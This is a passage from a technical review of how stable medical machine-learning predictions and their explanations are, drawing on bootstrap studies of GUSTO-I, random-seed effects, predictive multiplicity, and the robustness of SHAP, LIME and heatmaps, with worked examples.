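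A hospital can simulate such errors to estimate how they affect one patient's prediction. According to *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, simulation may be useful for estimating how laboratory uncertainty affects a model's output, although the field has no single agreed framework for calculating uncertainty. For the woman with pneumonia, software would generate thousands of plausible readings around 2.1 and run the model on each. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the tree would return 8 per cent in about one run in six and 31 per cent in the others. The logistic regression would return between 8 and 11 per cent in 95 per cent of the runs.

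In *Everything is Varied*, Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on records from 1,422 patients at two Italian hospitals. Their models used age, sex and routine blood results to predict whether a patient had COVID-19. They simulated the instrument's random measurement error and the natural fluctuation of a person's values around their own average. For a healthy person's white cell count, the published figures are 1.9 per cent of the value for the instrument and 11.1 per cent for natural fluctuation, which combine to √(1.9² + 11.1²) = 11.3 per cent.

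The researchers trained seven kinds of model, including logistic regression, and tested them on both the real blood results and the perturbed ones. All seven did significantly worse on the perturbed results. The best AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.69, and the best accuracy fell from 80 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

The true effect is probably smaller, because the printed formula for the noise uses a standard deviation where it should use a variance (the standard deviation squared). For calcium, which averaged 2.2 in these patients, the intended standard deviation was about 0.08. The formula as printed gives 0.28, which is larger than the spread of 0.17 among all the patients. Campagner and colleagues checked that the noise left the overall distribution of values much the same, but only for four other blood results, for which the formula gives about the right amount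 of noise or too little.

As a remedy, they added 100 noisy copies of each patient's data to the training set. The best models reached an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 79 per cent on perturbed results, presumably because they had learned not to rely on differences that the noise could erase.

Some models tolerate realistic noise without special training. *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier* describes a seven-marker blood test for early pancreatic cancer. Its developers measured how much each marker varied and simulated 100 perturbed datasets. The AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.971, but the share of stage I cancers that the test detected ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent, so some patients' results must have changed.

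Researchers can test the stability of an image model by taking a second picture. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* compared an algorithm's results on two photographs from the same visit. The results matched for 79 per cent of patients. Most of the mismatches involved the middle category, "indeterminate", but for 23 of 920 patients the result switched between "normal" and "precancer".

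### A different sample of patients

The training data can also vary. Any group of past patients is partly an accident of who came to the hospital and when, and another group of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model. Developers can't usually collect a second group, but they can imitate one by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the patients they already have. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, set out the test in seven steps:

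1. Use the finished model to calculate a risk *p̂ᵢ* for each patient *i* in the training data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from these patients at random, returning each one to the pool after the draw. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37 per cent won't appear at all.
3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating the original development process as exactly as possible, including the choice of inputs.
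4. Use the new model to calculate a risk for every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are *B* new models, where *B* is at least 200.
6. Store the results together, so that each patient has one original prediction and *B* alternatives.
7. Summarise how far the alternatives lie from the original.

The main summary is the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE). For patient *i* it is

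MAPE*ᵢ* = (1/*B*) Σ |*p̂ᵦᵢ* − *p̂ᵢ*|,

where *p̂ᵦᵢ* is the prediction from new model *b*, and the sum runs over all *B* of them. Suppose the woman's original risk was 24 per cent and four new models gave 20, 31, 22 and 27 per cent. The gaps are 4, 7, 2 and 3 points, so her MAPE is 4 points. The word "error" is loose here because nobody knows her true risk. The measure shows only how much the models disagree with the original.

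Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, applied the test to GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments with data on 40,830 patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with eight inputs, including age, sex and blood pressure. They used a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights towards zero and can remove an input. Then they repeated this using only 500 of the patients, 35 of whom died.

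| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| MAPE, average over patients | 0.28 points | 2.3 points |
| MAPE, worst patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |
| Alternatives to a stated risk of 20 per cent | About 15 to 25 per cent | About 0 to 80 per cent |

The c-statistic, also called the AUC, is the share of pairs (one patient who died, one who survived) that the model ranks correctly. The model built from 500 patients looks slightly better by this measure. Its bootstrap versions had similar c-statistics, mostly between 0.77 and 0.82.

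The c-statistic misses the problem for two reasons. It depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every patient's risk would leave it unchanged, even though many patients would drop below the treatment threshold. It is also an average over thousands of pairs, so large changes for a few patients barely affect it.

The range of 0 to 80 per cent overstates the typical disagreement because it includes extreme results. Even for the patient whose predictions differed most, the alternative models were an average of 14 percentage points away from the original. Differences of this size can still affect care. With a treatment threshold of 10 per cent, some patients with an estimated risk of 20 per cent had a 15 to 20 per cent chance of being placed below the threshold by another model. Riley and Collins call this chance the classification instability index.

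Both versions of the model are equally readable. A doctor could redo either sum on paper and get 20 per cent every time. This would confirm the arithmetic, but the instability is in the eight weights, and the calculation doesn't show how much they depended on which 500 patients the developers happened to have.

The amount of data needed depends on what has to be stable. Riley and Collins distinguish four levels: the average predicted risk, the overall distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups, and the risks of individuals. They simulated a population with an average risk of 50 per cent and trained 1,000 models, each on a sample of 100 people. Nearly all the models' average predictions fell between 42 and 58 per cent, but their predictions for one person with a true risk of about 50 per cent ranged from 14 to 85 per cent. With 385 people, the minimum sample size given by a standard formula,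 the average predictions were stable but individual predictions still varied widely. Even with 5,000 people, individual predictions could be off by about 10 percentage points.

The test can only reshuffle data from patients the developers already have, so a small or unrepresentative sample may make a model look more stable than it is. It also gives no information about other hospitals. The test can also be hard to run, because developers may be unable to repeat choices they made by eye, and training a large neural network 200 times often takes too much computing power.

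### The same patients and a different random seed

Training often involves chance even when the data stay the same. A neural network usually starts from random weights and processes the patients' data in a random order. Software generates these random choices from a number called the random seed, so a different seed produces a different network.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, proposed two measures of how this affects each patient. To find the prediction interval width, researchers train the model repeatedly, discard the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the patient's predictions, and measure the range of the rest. The decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of trained models that put the patient on opposite sides of the decision threshold. If 80 of 100 models put the woman above 20 per cent and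 20 put her below, then 80 × 20 = 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, and her flip rate is 32 per cent. The rate peaks at about 50 per cent, when the models split evenly.

Miller and Blume also used GUSTO-I, to compare a logistic regression with 9 parameters to a neural network with 34,381. They trained each model 100 times, on samples of 500 or 5,000 patients, and tested it on 10,000 others. The two models had similar overall accuracy, but the network's predictions for individual patients varied much more from one training run to the next under every condition.

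Interval width and flip rate did not rise together. The widest intervals belonged to high-risk patients, whereas flips mostly affected patients near the treatment threshold of about 7 per cent. A patient whose predicted risk varied between 30 and 60 per cent, for example, would have a wide interval but a flip rate of zero.

Miller and Blume give figures for a simulation with five inputs, two of which had no effect on the outcome. The table shows interval widths, in percentage points, for people with a true risk between 40 and 50 per cent.

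| Model | Adjustable numbers | New samples of 500 | New samples of 5,000 | New seeds, same 500 | New seeds, same 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact fitting | 6 | 26.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random fitting | 6 | 24.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products | 21 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 281 | 38.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
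| Network, two hidden layers | 33,841 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 9.3 |

They conclude that for flexible networks, a new seed can matter about as much as a new sample of patients. The table supports this only in part. For the larger network, new seeds produced 60 per cent as much variation as new samples with 5,000 people, but less than 30 per cent as much with 500.

The table also shows that a model's type is a poor guide to its stability. With 500 people, the logistic regression with squared and product terms varied slightly more than the smaller neural network. The two plain logistic regressions had the same form and equally readable weights, but only the one fitted with a random method changed with the seed. That method may stop near the single best solution rather than exactly at it.

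The seed can also determine which patients' predictions are sensitive to changes in their records. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes two networks that predict kidney injury within 48 hours and differ only in their seeds. The researchers altered the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory tests doctors had ordered. Some decisions flipped in both networks, but for different sets of patients.

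### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same patient different predictions. New training samples, new random seeds and the many choices developers make when building a model all produce it.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how these choices affect predictions of whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining measurements and filling in missing values, and training data from 3 hospitals, which gave 594 combinations. For each combination, they trained models on 100 random samples, then used all 59,400 models to make predictions for the same 100 patients. To study large training sets, they generated artificial patients that resembled the real ones.

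When only the sample varied, more data removed most of the instability. The middle 95 per cent of a patient's predictions spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 with 10,000. When everything varied, the average span was still 39 points with 10,000 patients, and one patient's predictions spanned 99. At a threshold of 10 per cent for recommending surgery, an average of 12 per cent of the models trained on 400 patients disagreed with the majority decision about a patient, compared with 11 per cent of those trained on 10,000.

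The average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout, so the usual measure of quality did not reveal the problem. Much the same pattern appeared within each class of model, including logistic regression, so opaque methods were not the cause. Part of the 39 points reflects real differences between hospitals, which are a matter of robustness in the wider medical sense.

A bootstrap test misses most of this variation because it repeats the developers' own choices in every resample. A hospital that has only one team's model cannot know what another competent team's model would have predicted for the same patient.

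Changing only the random seed can create multiplicity in image models too. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, eye scans and breast ultrasound. Within each group of 50, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. At least two of the 50 disagreed on between 1.2 per cent of images (for one network design on blood cells) and 50 per cent (for another on breast ultrasound).

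In the 50 per cent figure, an image counts as unstable if even one of 50 networks dissents, and the ultrasound set had only 546 training images. "Equally valid" is also a loose description, because Lockfisch and colleagues treated two networks as equally good if the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlapped. With only 156 ultrasound test images, networks could differ a good deal and still meet that standard. Far fewer networks matched the best one under a stricter test that compared them image by image. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12 per cent did.

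Developers usually pick the network that scores best on the validation set. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this score predicted test-set performance poorly, so the choice among these networks was close to arbitrary. A patient with an unstable image could receive a different diagnosis depending on which network was chosen.

### Ways to reduce instability

More training data is the most reliable way to reduce instability caused by sampling, as the GUSTO-I results show, but it does much less to reduce instability caused by differences in method, as seen in the ovarian models.

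Limiting a model's complexity also helps, particularly when data are scarce. Riley and Collins trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 752 GUSTO-I patients with seven inputs. The software's default settings let each tree grow to any depth, and the average MAPE was 4.7 points. Limiting the trees to three levels of splits reduced it to 1.9, the same as for a lasso regression on those patients. A deep tree can end in groups of a few patients, where one extra death sharply changes the group's estimated risk. A tree with three levels has at most eight groups, so they average at least 94 patients each.

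Two common practices made the forests less stable. One was letting the software choose its settings from the data, which added another source of variation. The other was holding back 300 of the 752 patients to adjust the predicted probabilities afterwards. This raised the MAPE from 1.9 to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients were left for training.

Averaging several models works because their accidental errors partly cancel. If each model's prediction has variance *σ*², and any two predictions have correlation *ρ*, then the average of *B* models has variance

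*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*B*.

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. Averaging over seeds can therefore remove nearly all the variation that seeds cause. Averaging over bootstrap samples is less effective because they all come from the same original patients. Riley and colleagues make the same point about random forests and similar methods, which reduce instability but are still limited by a small dataset.

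Averaging also smooths out jumps. Suppose the hospital replaced its one-split tree with 100 such trees, whose splits were spread evenly between lactates of 1.5 and 2.5. A rise in lactate from 1.9 to 2.1 would cross only 20 of the splits, so the average risk would increase by 4.6 points instead of 23.

A forest is harder to read than a single tree. The doctor could read one of those trees at a glance, but she would not read 100 of them at the bedside. A forest of 100 trees with three levels each can contain 700 splits. She could still inspect any one split, but nobody could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.

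Logistic regressions are an exception. If developers average the models' totals before converting them to probabilities, the result is a single logistic regression whose weights are the averages of the original weights. It is as easy to read as the original models, except that an input dropped by some of them will reappear with a small weight. Developers can average the curves of additive models in the same way. Those who want a stable, readable model should therefore consider averaging models of these kinds before trying a forest.

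Other systems average in different ways. *Precision diagnostics in transplanted organs using microarray-assessed gene expression* describes a test for transplant rejection that reports the median of 12 algorithms. For one type of rejection, the median had a higher AUC than any of the 12, and for another it ranked second. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* describes a method for images that needs only one trained network. The software runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results. In four medical tasks, this made predictions from images taken at the same visit more repeatable, especially near the boundaries between categories.

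Disagreement between models can also show when to withhold a prediction. Lockfisch and colleagues grouped their networks into sets of two, five or ten and accepted a diagnosis only if the whole set agreed. This generally improved accuracy and stability, but more cases went to a human expert. This method could not catch errors that all the networks shared, which were common on the chest X-rays.

A larger network can be more or less stable than a smaller one. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million, accuracy on eye scans rose from 86.7 to 91.1 per cent, and the share of stable images rose by about 10 percentage points. On three other kinds of image, neither changed much. In Miller and Blume's simulation, the larger network was less stable and no more accurate. The most likely explanation is that extra complexity helps when it resolves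 previously borderline cases, and otherwise only increases the influence of chance.

### Can an unstable model still be worth using?

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's benefit to patients as a group is enough to justify using it, however uncertain its predictions for individuals are. Riley and Collins agree that a model can benefit the group even when its predictions for individuals are unstable. For example, prescribing statins to everyone with a predicted ten-year risk above 10 per cent may prevent many heart attacks, even if another model would have put a somewhat different set of people above that threshold.

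Researchers measure this kind of benefit with a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = (true alarms)/*n* − (false alarms)/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the decision threshold. With a threshold of 20 per cent, a false alarm counts for a quarter of a true one. Imagine that two models each flag 100 of 1,000 patients and correctly identify 40 of the 50 who will deteriorate. Both have a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.060 × 0.25 = 0.025. But suppose only 30 of the 40 are the same people. The hospital gains equally from either model, while for 20 patients who will deteriorate, the choice between them determines whether anyone is warned.

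Instability may also be harmless if it occurs far from any decision threshold. Doctors deciding whether to continue blood thinners after a clot may use risk thresholds between 3 and 20 per cent. Riley and Collins point out that if a patient's predicted risk varied between 50 and 100 per cent, the treatment would rarely change.

There is also a philosophical argument for tolerating disagreement between models. Barreñada and colleagues note that a predicted risk describes a group of similar patients, and that every patient belongs to many groups. The woman is 71, has pneumonia and has a lactate of 2.1, and the groups defined by each of these facts may have different risks. Two models that use different inputs can therefore disagree without either being wrong. This argument does not justify the disagreement in the GUSTO-I results, because those models used the same candidate inputs for each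 patient.

Lockfisch and colleagues object on ethical grounds to relying on group benefit. Patients arguably have a right to treatment that is not arbitrary, and they can't give informed consent to a decision that depends on a random seed. Treatment is already somewhat arbitrary without a model, because doctors disagree with one another. But a patient can ask a doctor for reasons or seek a second opinion, while a single number on a screen doesn't show that an equally good model would have produced a different one.

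Benefit to patients as a group is a good reason to use an unstable model when the alternative is no model, but it doesn't justify presenting an estimate of 24 per cent to a patient as though it were precise. Nor does it justify choosing an unstable model over an equally useful stable one, and Riley and colleagues recommend the more stable model when there is such a choice.

A model's benefit to the population may also be unstable. Riley and Collins fitted a logistic regression to 300 GUSTO-I patients and calculated the net benefit of each bootstrap version. At risk thresholds up to 20 per cent, every version did better than treating nobody. Between 30 and 50 per cent, some did better and others did worse. Developers who defend an unstable model by its benefit to the population therefore need to show that the benefit holds across the bootstrap versions at the thresholds doctors will use.

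## How stable are the explanations themselves?

The list beside the woman's 24 per cent gives nine points to her lactate, six to her breathing rate and four to her age. This list can change even if the 24 per cent doesn't. A repeat lactate test may give a slightly different reading, or the explanation method may draw different random samples. The developers may retrain the model, or the hospital may buy software that uses another explanation method. These causes need separate tests because they have different remedies. For example, more computing time reduces sampling noise but doesn't help if a retrained model relies on different inputs.

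### Measuring how far an explanation moves

In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure that applies local sensitivity to explanations instead of predictions. If *E*(*x*) is the list of scores for a patient with data *x*, the measure is

*L*(*x*) = max ‖*E*(*x′*) − *E*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x′* − *x*‖,

where *x′* runs over all the inputs within some small distance of *x*, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Mathematicians call this a local Lipschitz constant.

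Suppose the woman's lactate had been 2.0 instead of 2.1 and her risk had stayed at 24 per cent, but the scores had changed to five for lactate, five for breathing rate and nine for age. These are changes of −4, −1 and +5, so the explanation would have moved by √(16 + 1 + 25) = 6.5 points. If one unit of distance is a typical measurement error of 0.1 millimoles, the ratio is 6.5. A similar error in her breathing rate might change only one score by one point, for a ratio of 1. The measure is the largest ratio among all the neighbours, so testing a random selection of them may underestimate it but can't overestimate it.

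Some of this movement can come from the model. SHAP's scores add up to the gap between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, so if the patient's prediction jumps by 23 points, as it did in the one-split tree, the scores have to shift by 23 points in total. The scores can also shift when the prediction stays the same, because different sets of scores can have the same total (9 + 6 + 4 and 5 + 5 + 9 both equal 19).

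Many heatmaps are less stable because they depend on the model's slope, which is how fast the output changes as a pixel changes. For example, the predicted risk might include a fine ripple of 0.1 × sin(100*x*) percentage points, where *x* is a pixel's value. The ripple never changes the risk by more than 0.1 points, but its slope varies between −10 and +10 points per unit of *x*. A tiny change in *x* can therefore reverse the sign of the pixel's score while the prediction barely changes.

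In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues made small changes to images that greatly altered the heatmaps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) credits them as the first to do this. Because Ghorbani and colleagues searched for these changes deliberately, their work tests robustness in the narrow sense. Much cruder changes can have a similar effect. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites an experiment in which adding a constant to the input data made several kinds of heatmap misleading, although the network's predictions were identical.

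### Noise in health records and medical images

In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on four public health datasets with 520 to 26,284 records each. They used LIME, SHAP and Anchors to explain a random forest. Anchors produces a rule, such as "lactate above 2 and age over 65", under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. They also tested two models with built-in explanations: an additive model descended from Caruana's, and TabNet, a neural network that selects a few inputs for each patient. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input and summed the absolute changes in the scores.

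| Explanation | Caesarean section | Diabetic retinopathy | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random forest | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.067 |
| SHAP, random forest | 0.0002 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| Additive model | 0.0000 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.0000 |
| TabNet | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0000 | 0.020 |

LIME's scores changed a few times as much as SHAP's on two datasets, and hundreds of times as much on the other two. The comparison is fair because both methods explained the same forest. The other rows are harder to compare, since the additive model's scores are normally in log odds and TabNet's are selection weights.

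Anchors has no scores, so Qureshi and colleagues measured changes in its rules differently. They counted the inputs that appeared in both the old and new rules, divided by the number that appeared in either, and subtracted the result from 1. If a rule about lactate and age becomes a rule about lactate and breathing rate, the change is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The average change was 0.72 on the breast cancer data, where rules had about two conditions, so a typical rule lost at least one of them after noise that was supposed to be negligible. The averages on the other datasets ranged from 0.33 to 0.56.

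The near-zero figures are weaker evidence of stability than they look. Many health records contain yes-or-no answers coded as 0 or 1, and noise of 0.01 won't affect a tree that splits them at 0.5. Qureshi and colleagues warn that their noise takes no account of categories or physiological ranges, so the results don't show how the explanations would behave under realistic variation between measurements. The noise that Campagner and colleagues based on laboratory error would be a better starting point. TabNet's explanations scored perfectly for stability on breast cancer even though the network classified only 43 per cent of those patients correctly, so a stable explanation can come from an inaccurate model.

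Repetto and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods and eight networks under more realistic conditions, using skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. To imitate ordinary faults, they lowered the contrast, compressed the files or added speckle. They also attacked 100 images per method with a program that could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels and could not change the predicted label. The table shows the similarity between the old and new heatmaps for one network, ResNet50, on skin photographs, where 1 means identical.

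| Change to the image | Network's accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Deliberate attack | 91% | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The network was 91 per cent accurate on the original photographs. Compression lowered its accuracy by 14 points and speckle by 18, so many of its predictions must have changed, and an accurate heatmap should change with them. Lower contrast and the attack are better tests of the explanations. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, were almost unaffected by lower contrast but changed a great deal under attack. A hospital that tested the method only with ordinary image faults would have missed this instability.

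Which method looks more stable can also depend on the measure. When contrast was lowered for another network, VGG16, Grad-CAM++ was more stable than SmoothGrad by the similarity score (0.89 against 0.77), but much less stable by the straight-line distance between the maps (23.1 against 6.0). Repetto and colleagues recommend using several measures, and added their own, which treats two maps as similar if they highlight neighbouring pixels.

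### The method's own random sampling

SmoothGrad's scores in the table hardly vary, although the four changes differ greatly in severity. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps from many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and this noise may account for much of the difference between the heatmaps before and after a change. If so, two runs on the same unaltered photograph would also have a similarity of about 0.6. LIME's scores on the four health datasets are also suspiciously even, whereas SHAP's vary more than fiftyfold. Anyone who tests an explanation method with random steps should therefore first run it twice on the same unaltered case to measure how much its explanations vary by chance.

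Qureshi and colleagues used a version of SHAP that calculates the scores for a forest exactly. For most other models, SHAP has to estimate its scores from a random sample. The exact calculation may be why SHAP did well in their study, even though Di Martino and Delmastro report that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found LIME and SHAP less stable than gradient-based heatmaps.

Sampling error can change which of the woman's measurements ranks first. Her lactate adds 7 points if SHAP adds it before her breathing rate and 11 if it adds it afterwards. The true average is 9, with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate from *m* random orders has a standard error of 2/√*m*, which is 1 point with four orders and 0.2 points with 100. With four orders, there is a 1 in 16 chance that lactate comes before breathing rate every time. The screen would then show 8 points for breathing rate and 7 for lactate,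 wrongly ranking breathing rate first.

Instability caused by sampling is the easiest kind to reduce, since taking four times as many samples halves the sampling error. Some developers instead fix the random seed so that the same record always produces the same list. This hides the variation from the doctor without reducing it, because a different seed would still produce a different list.

### A retrained model

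Retraining is harder to deal with because the model itself changes. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) warns that a network retrained from a different random initialization may learn a very different set of features, even with the same architecture and training data.

In 2021, Arun and colleagues compared heatmaps of chest X-rays from separately trained networks of the same design, and from networks of different designs. Agreement between designs was consistently low, according to Elangovan and Ting (2026) in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. Agreement between networks of the same design depended on the design, and the most repeatable heatmap method on the InceptionV3 network did not do as well on DenseNet-121. Tests of this sort also covered whether a map found the abnormality and whether it changed when researchers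 scrambled the network. Most heatmap methods failed, according to *DBCE* (2023), which proposes a replacement for them.

Few researchers repeated such checks on brain scans. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviewed 75 studies, of which 62 did not test whether their explanations were stable. Three studies trained the same model design on different groups of people and concluded that the explanations agreed. In one, the correlation between the two sets of maps was 0.59, which means that about a third of the variation in one set matched the other (0.59² ≈ 0.35). This correlation is well above chance, but a doctor might not call it agreement. The maps were also averages over many people, which are usually more stable than one patient's map.

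Newer work makes retraining part of the analysis. *XAI-Refine* (2026), which estimates a person's age from a brain scan, trains each version of its model with several random seeds and runs the same explanation analysis on every copy.

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) gives the strongest argument for this practice. This large study used brain scans from UK Biobank, a British health database, and ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease, to compare seven measures of explanation quality across eight attribution methods. It tested whether each measure favoured explanations that matched clinical evidence: local differences in brain tissue, the volumes of brain regions, and the judgement of expert radiologists. Many widely used measures had almost no correlation with this evidence. The only measure that did well throughout was how closely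 a method's explanations agreed when the researchers retrained the network from different random starts.

### Several methods for one model

Different explanation methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Elangovan and Ting report that 84 per cent of practitioners in a survey by Krishna and colleagues had encountered such conflicts. Methods can even differ on whether a feature supports a prediction or counts against it. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) describes a phone app that a classifier labelled as malicious. LIME's explanation showed the app's permission to read text messages as evidence for that label, while SHAP's showed it as evidence against.

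Qureshi and colleagues measured how similarly LIME and SHAP ranked the most important inputs to their random forest. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.66 for early diabetes, 0.46 for Caesarean sections, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic retinopathy.

LIME probably causes most of the disagreement between the rankings on the retinopathy data. Its small linear model is supposed to approximate the forest near each patient, but the two models predicted the same class for only 54 per cent of patients. On the breast cancer data they predicted the same class for 98 per cent, yet the rankings still barely agreed. Many of the breast cancer inputs describe the size and shape of the same cells, so two methods can assign very different importance to each input and both still reproduce the prediction.

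Elangovan and Ting argue that stability is a property of a model and an explanation method together, so any claim that a model's explanations are stable should name the method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. For the first ten rounds of training, they kept most of each network fixed as it had been for everyday photographs, and for the next ten they let more of it adapt to X-rays. They compared each network's heatmaps from round 8 with those from round 19, using the 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. Overlap is the area both maps highlight divided by the area either highlights.

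| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 looks most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 ranked last with both methods. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. All three networks had an AUC above 0.99 by round 19, and accuracy would not have shown the difference in stability between them.

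The study compared two stages of training and did not perturb the images. Each network learned a good deal between the stages, and its AUC rose from about 0.97. Elangovan and Ting kept only correctly classified images so that corrected mistakes would not affect the result, but a network can give the same right answer at both stages for different reasons. Some of the change in the maps may therefore accurately reflect a change in those reasons. The averages also depend heavily on tuberculosis, which made up 4 per cent of the test images but more than half of the weighting. DenseNet201's two scores are nearly equal because its LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ maps changed by similar amounts, but the two methods may still have highlighted different parts of its images.

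Elangovan and Ting recommend reporting at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and choosing networks whose explanations are stable under both. One objection is that methods that measure different things should be expected to disagree. They accept this but think it supports their case, since a single method then can't justify a general claim about stability. That seems right as a rule about what researchers may claim. It is less useful to a doctor with two conflicting heatmaps, and combining them into one map would hide the conflict without resolving it.

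Schuster and Boge treat agreement between explanation methods as evidence for an explanation, reasoning that methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same error. They require that the methods be meant to explain the same thing, so a summary of the whole model can't confirm an explanation for one patient. Each method must also be reliable by itself, because several bad methods can agree.

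### Ranges and guarantees

Software can show how much a score varies instead of just the score. Suppose the developers retrain the pneumonia model on 200 bootstrap samples and explain the woman's prediction each time. Her lactate might then add between 3 and 15 points in 95 per cent of the models, and her age between 1 and 8. Because these ranges overlap, her doctor would have reason not to make much of the order of the list. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends both resampling and repeated training to measure this variation.

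Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP obtain a range without retraining. They calculate which values are plausible for each weight in the small linear model, given the altered copies of the record tried so far. The range narrows as the software tries more copies, so a developer can choose a width in advance and stop when the range reaches it.

A Bayesian range describes uncertainty about the explanation of one finished model, while a bootstrap range also includes the differences between retrained models. If sampling gives the lactate score a standard deviation of 1 point and retraining gives it 3, the total is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 points. Unlimited sampling would only reduce this to 3. A narrow Bayesian range can therefore be falsely reassuring when training on other patients would have produced quite different explanations.

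Other researchers, such as Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, look for mathematical guarantees. They hide every input from the model except those that an explanation marks as important, then restore a few of the hidden inputs and check whether the prediction changes. An explanation has hard stability of radius *r* if restoring any set of up to *r* hidden inputs leaves the prediction the same. Soft stability is the share of such restorations that leave it the same.

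Suppose the woman's record has ten inputs, and the explanation marks lactate, breathing rate and age. There are 29 ways to restore at most two of the other seven inputs (one with none restored, seven with one and 21 with two). If the prediction changes whenever her immune-suppressing drug is restored, it changes in seven of the 29 cases. The explanation then has no hard stability, even at radius 1, but its soft stability at radius 2 is 22/29, or 76 per cent.

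Checking every case is impossible for images. Jin and colleagues divided each picture into 196 patches and kept 49, which leaves about a thousand trillion ways to restore up to ten. They therefore estimate soft stability from *N* random restorations, where

*N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

guarantees that the estimate is within *ε* of the true share with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 per cent probability, 738 restorations are enough, whatever the model. If 59 random restorations all leave the prediction unchanged, a similar formula gives 95 per cent confidence that no more than 5 per cent of all restorations would change it. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, although it allows for some exceptions, which true hard stability doesn't.

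An earlier method gave a strict guarantee, but only for a modified model that averages its predictions over copies with randomly hidden inputs. With three-quarters of the inputs hidden, the guarantee covered at most two restored inputs, and accuracy fell noticeably. The sampling method works on the original model. In tests on everyday photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than gradient-based methods, while on tweets the methods' scores were hard to tell apart. Jin and colleagues did not test medical data.

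Their guarantee covers whether the marked inputs are enough to determine the prediction, but not whether the method would mark the same inputs on a second run or after a small change in the woman's lactate. An explanation could therefore have perfect soft stability and still fail the Lipschitz test.

### Should an explanation be stable?

A program that traced the outlines in a chest X-ray and ignored the network would be very stable but useless as an explanation. It would give the same picture for any network, before or after retraining, and nearly the same picture if slight noise were added to the X-ray. According to Elangovan and Ting, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that Guided Backpropagation, a popular heatmap method, behaved much like an edge detector. The experiment with scrambled networks described earlier revealed the same weakness in several popular methods.

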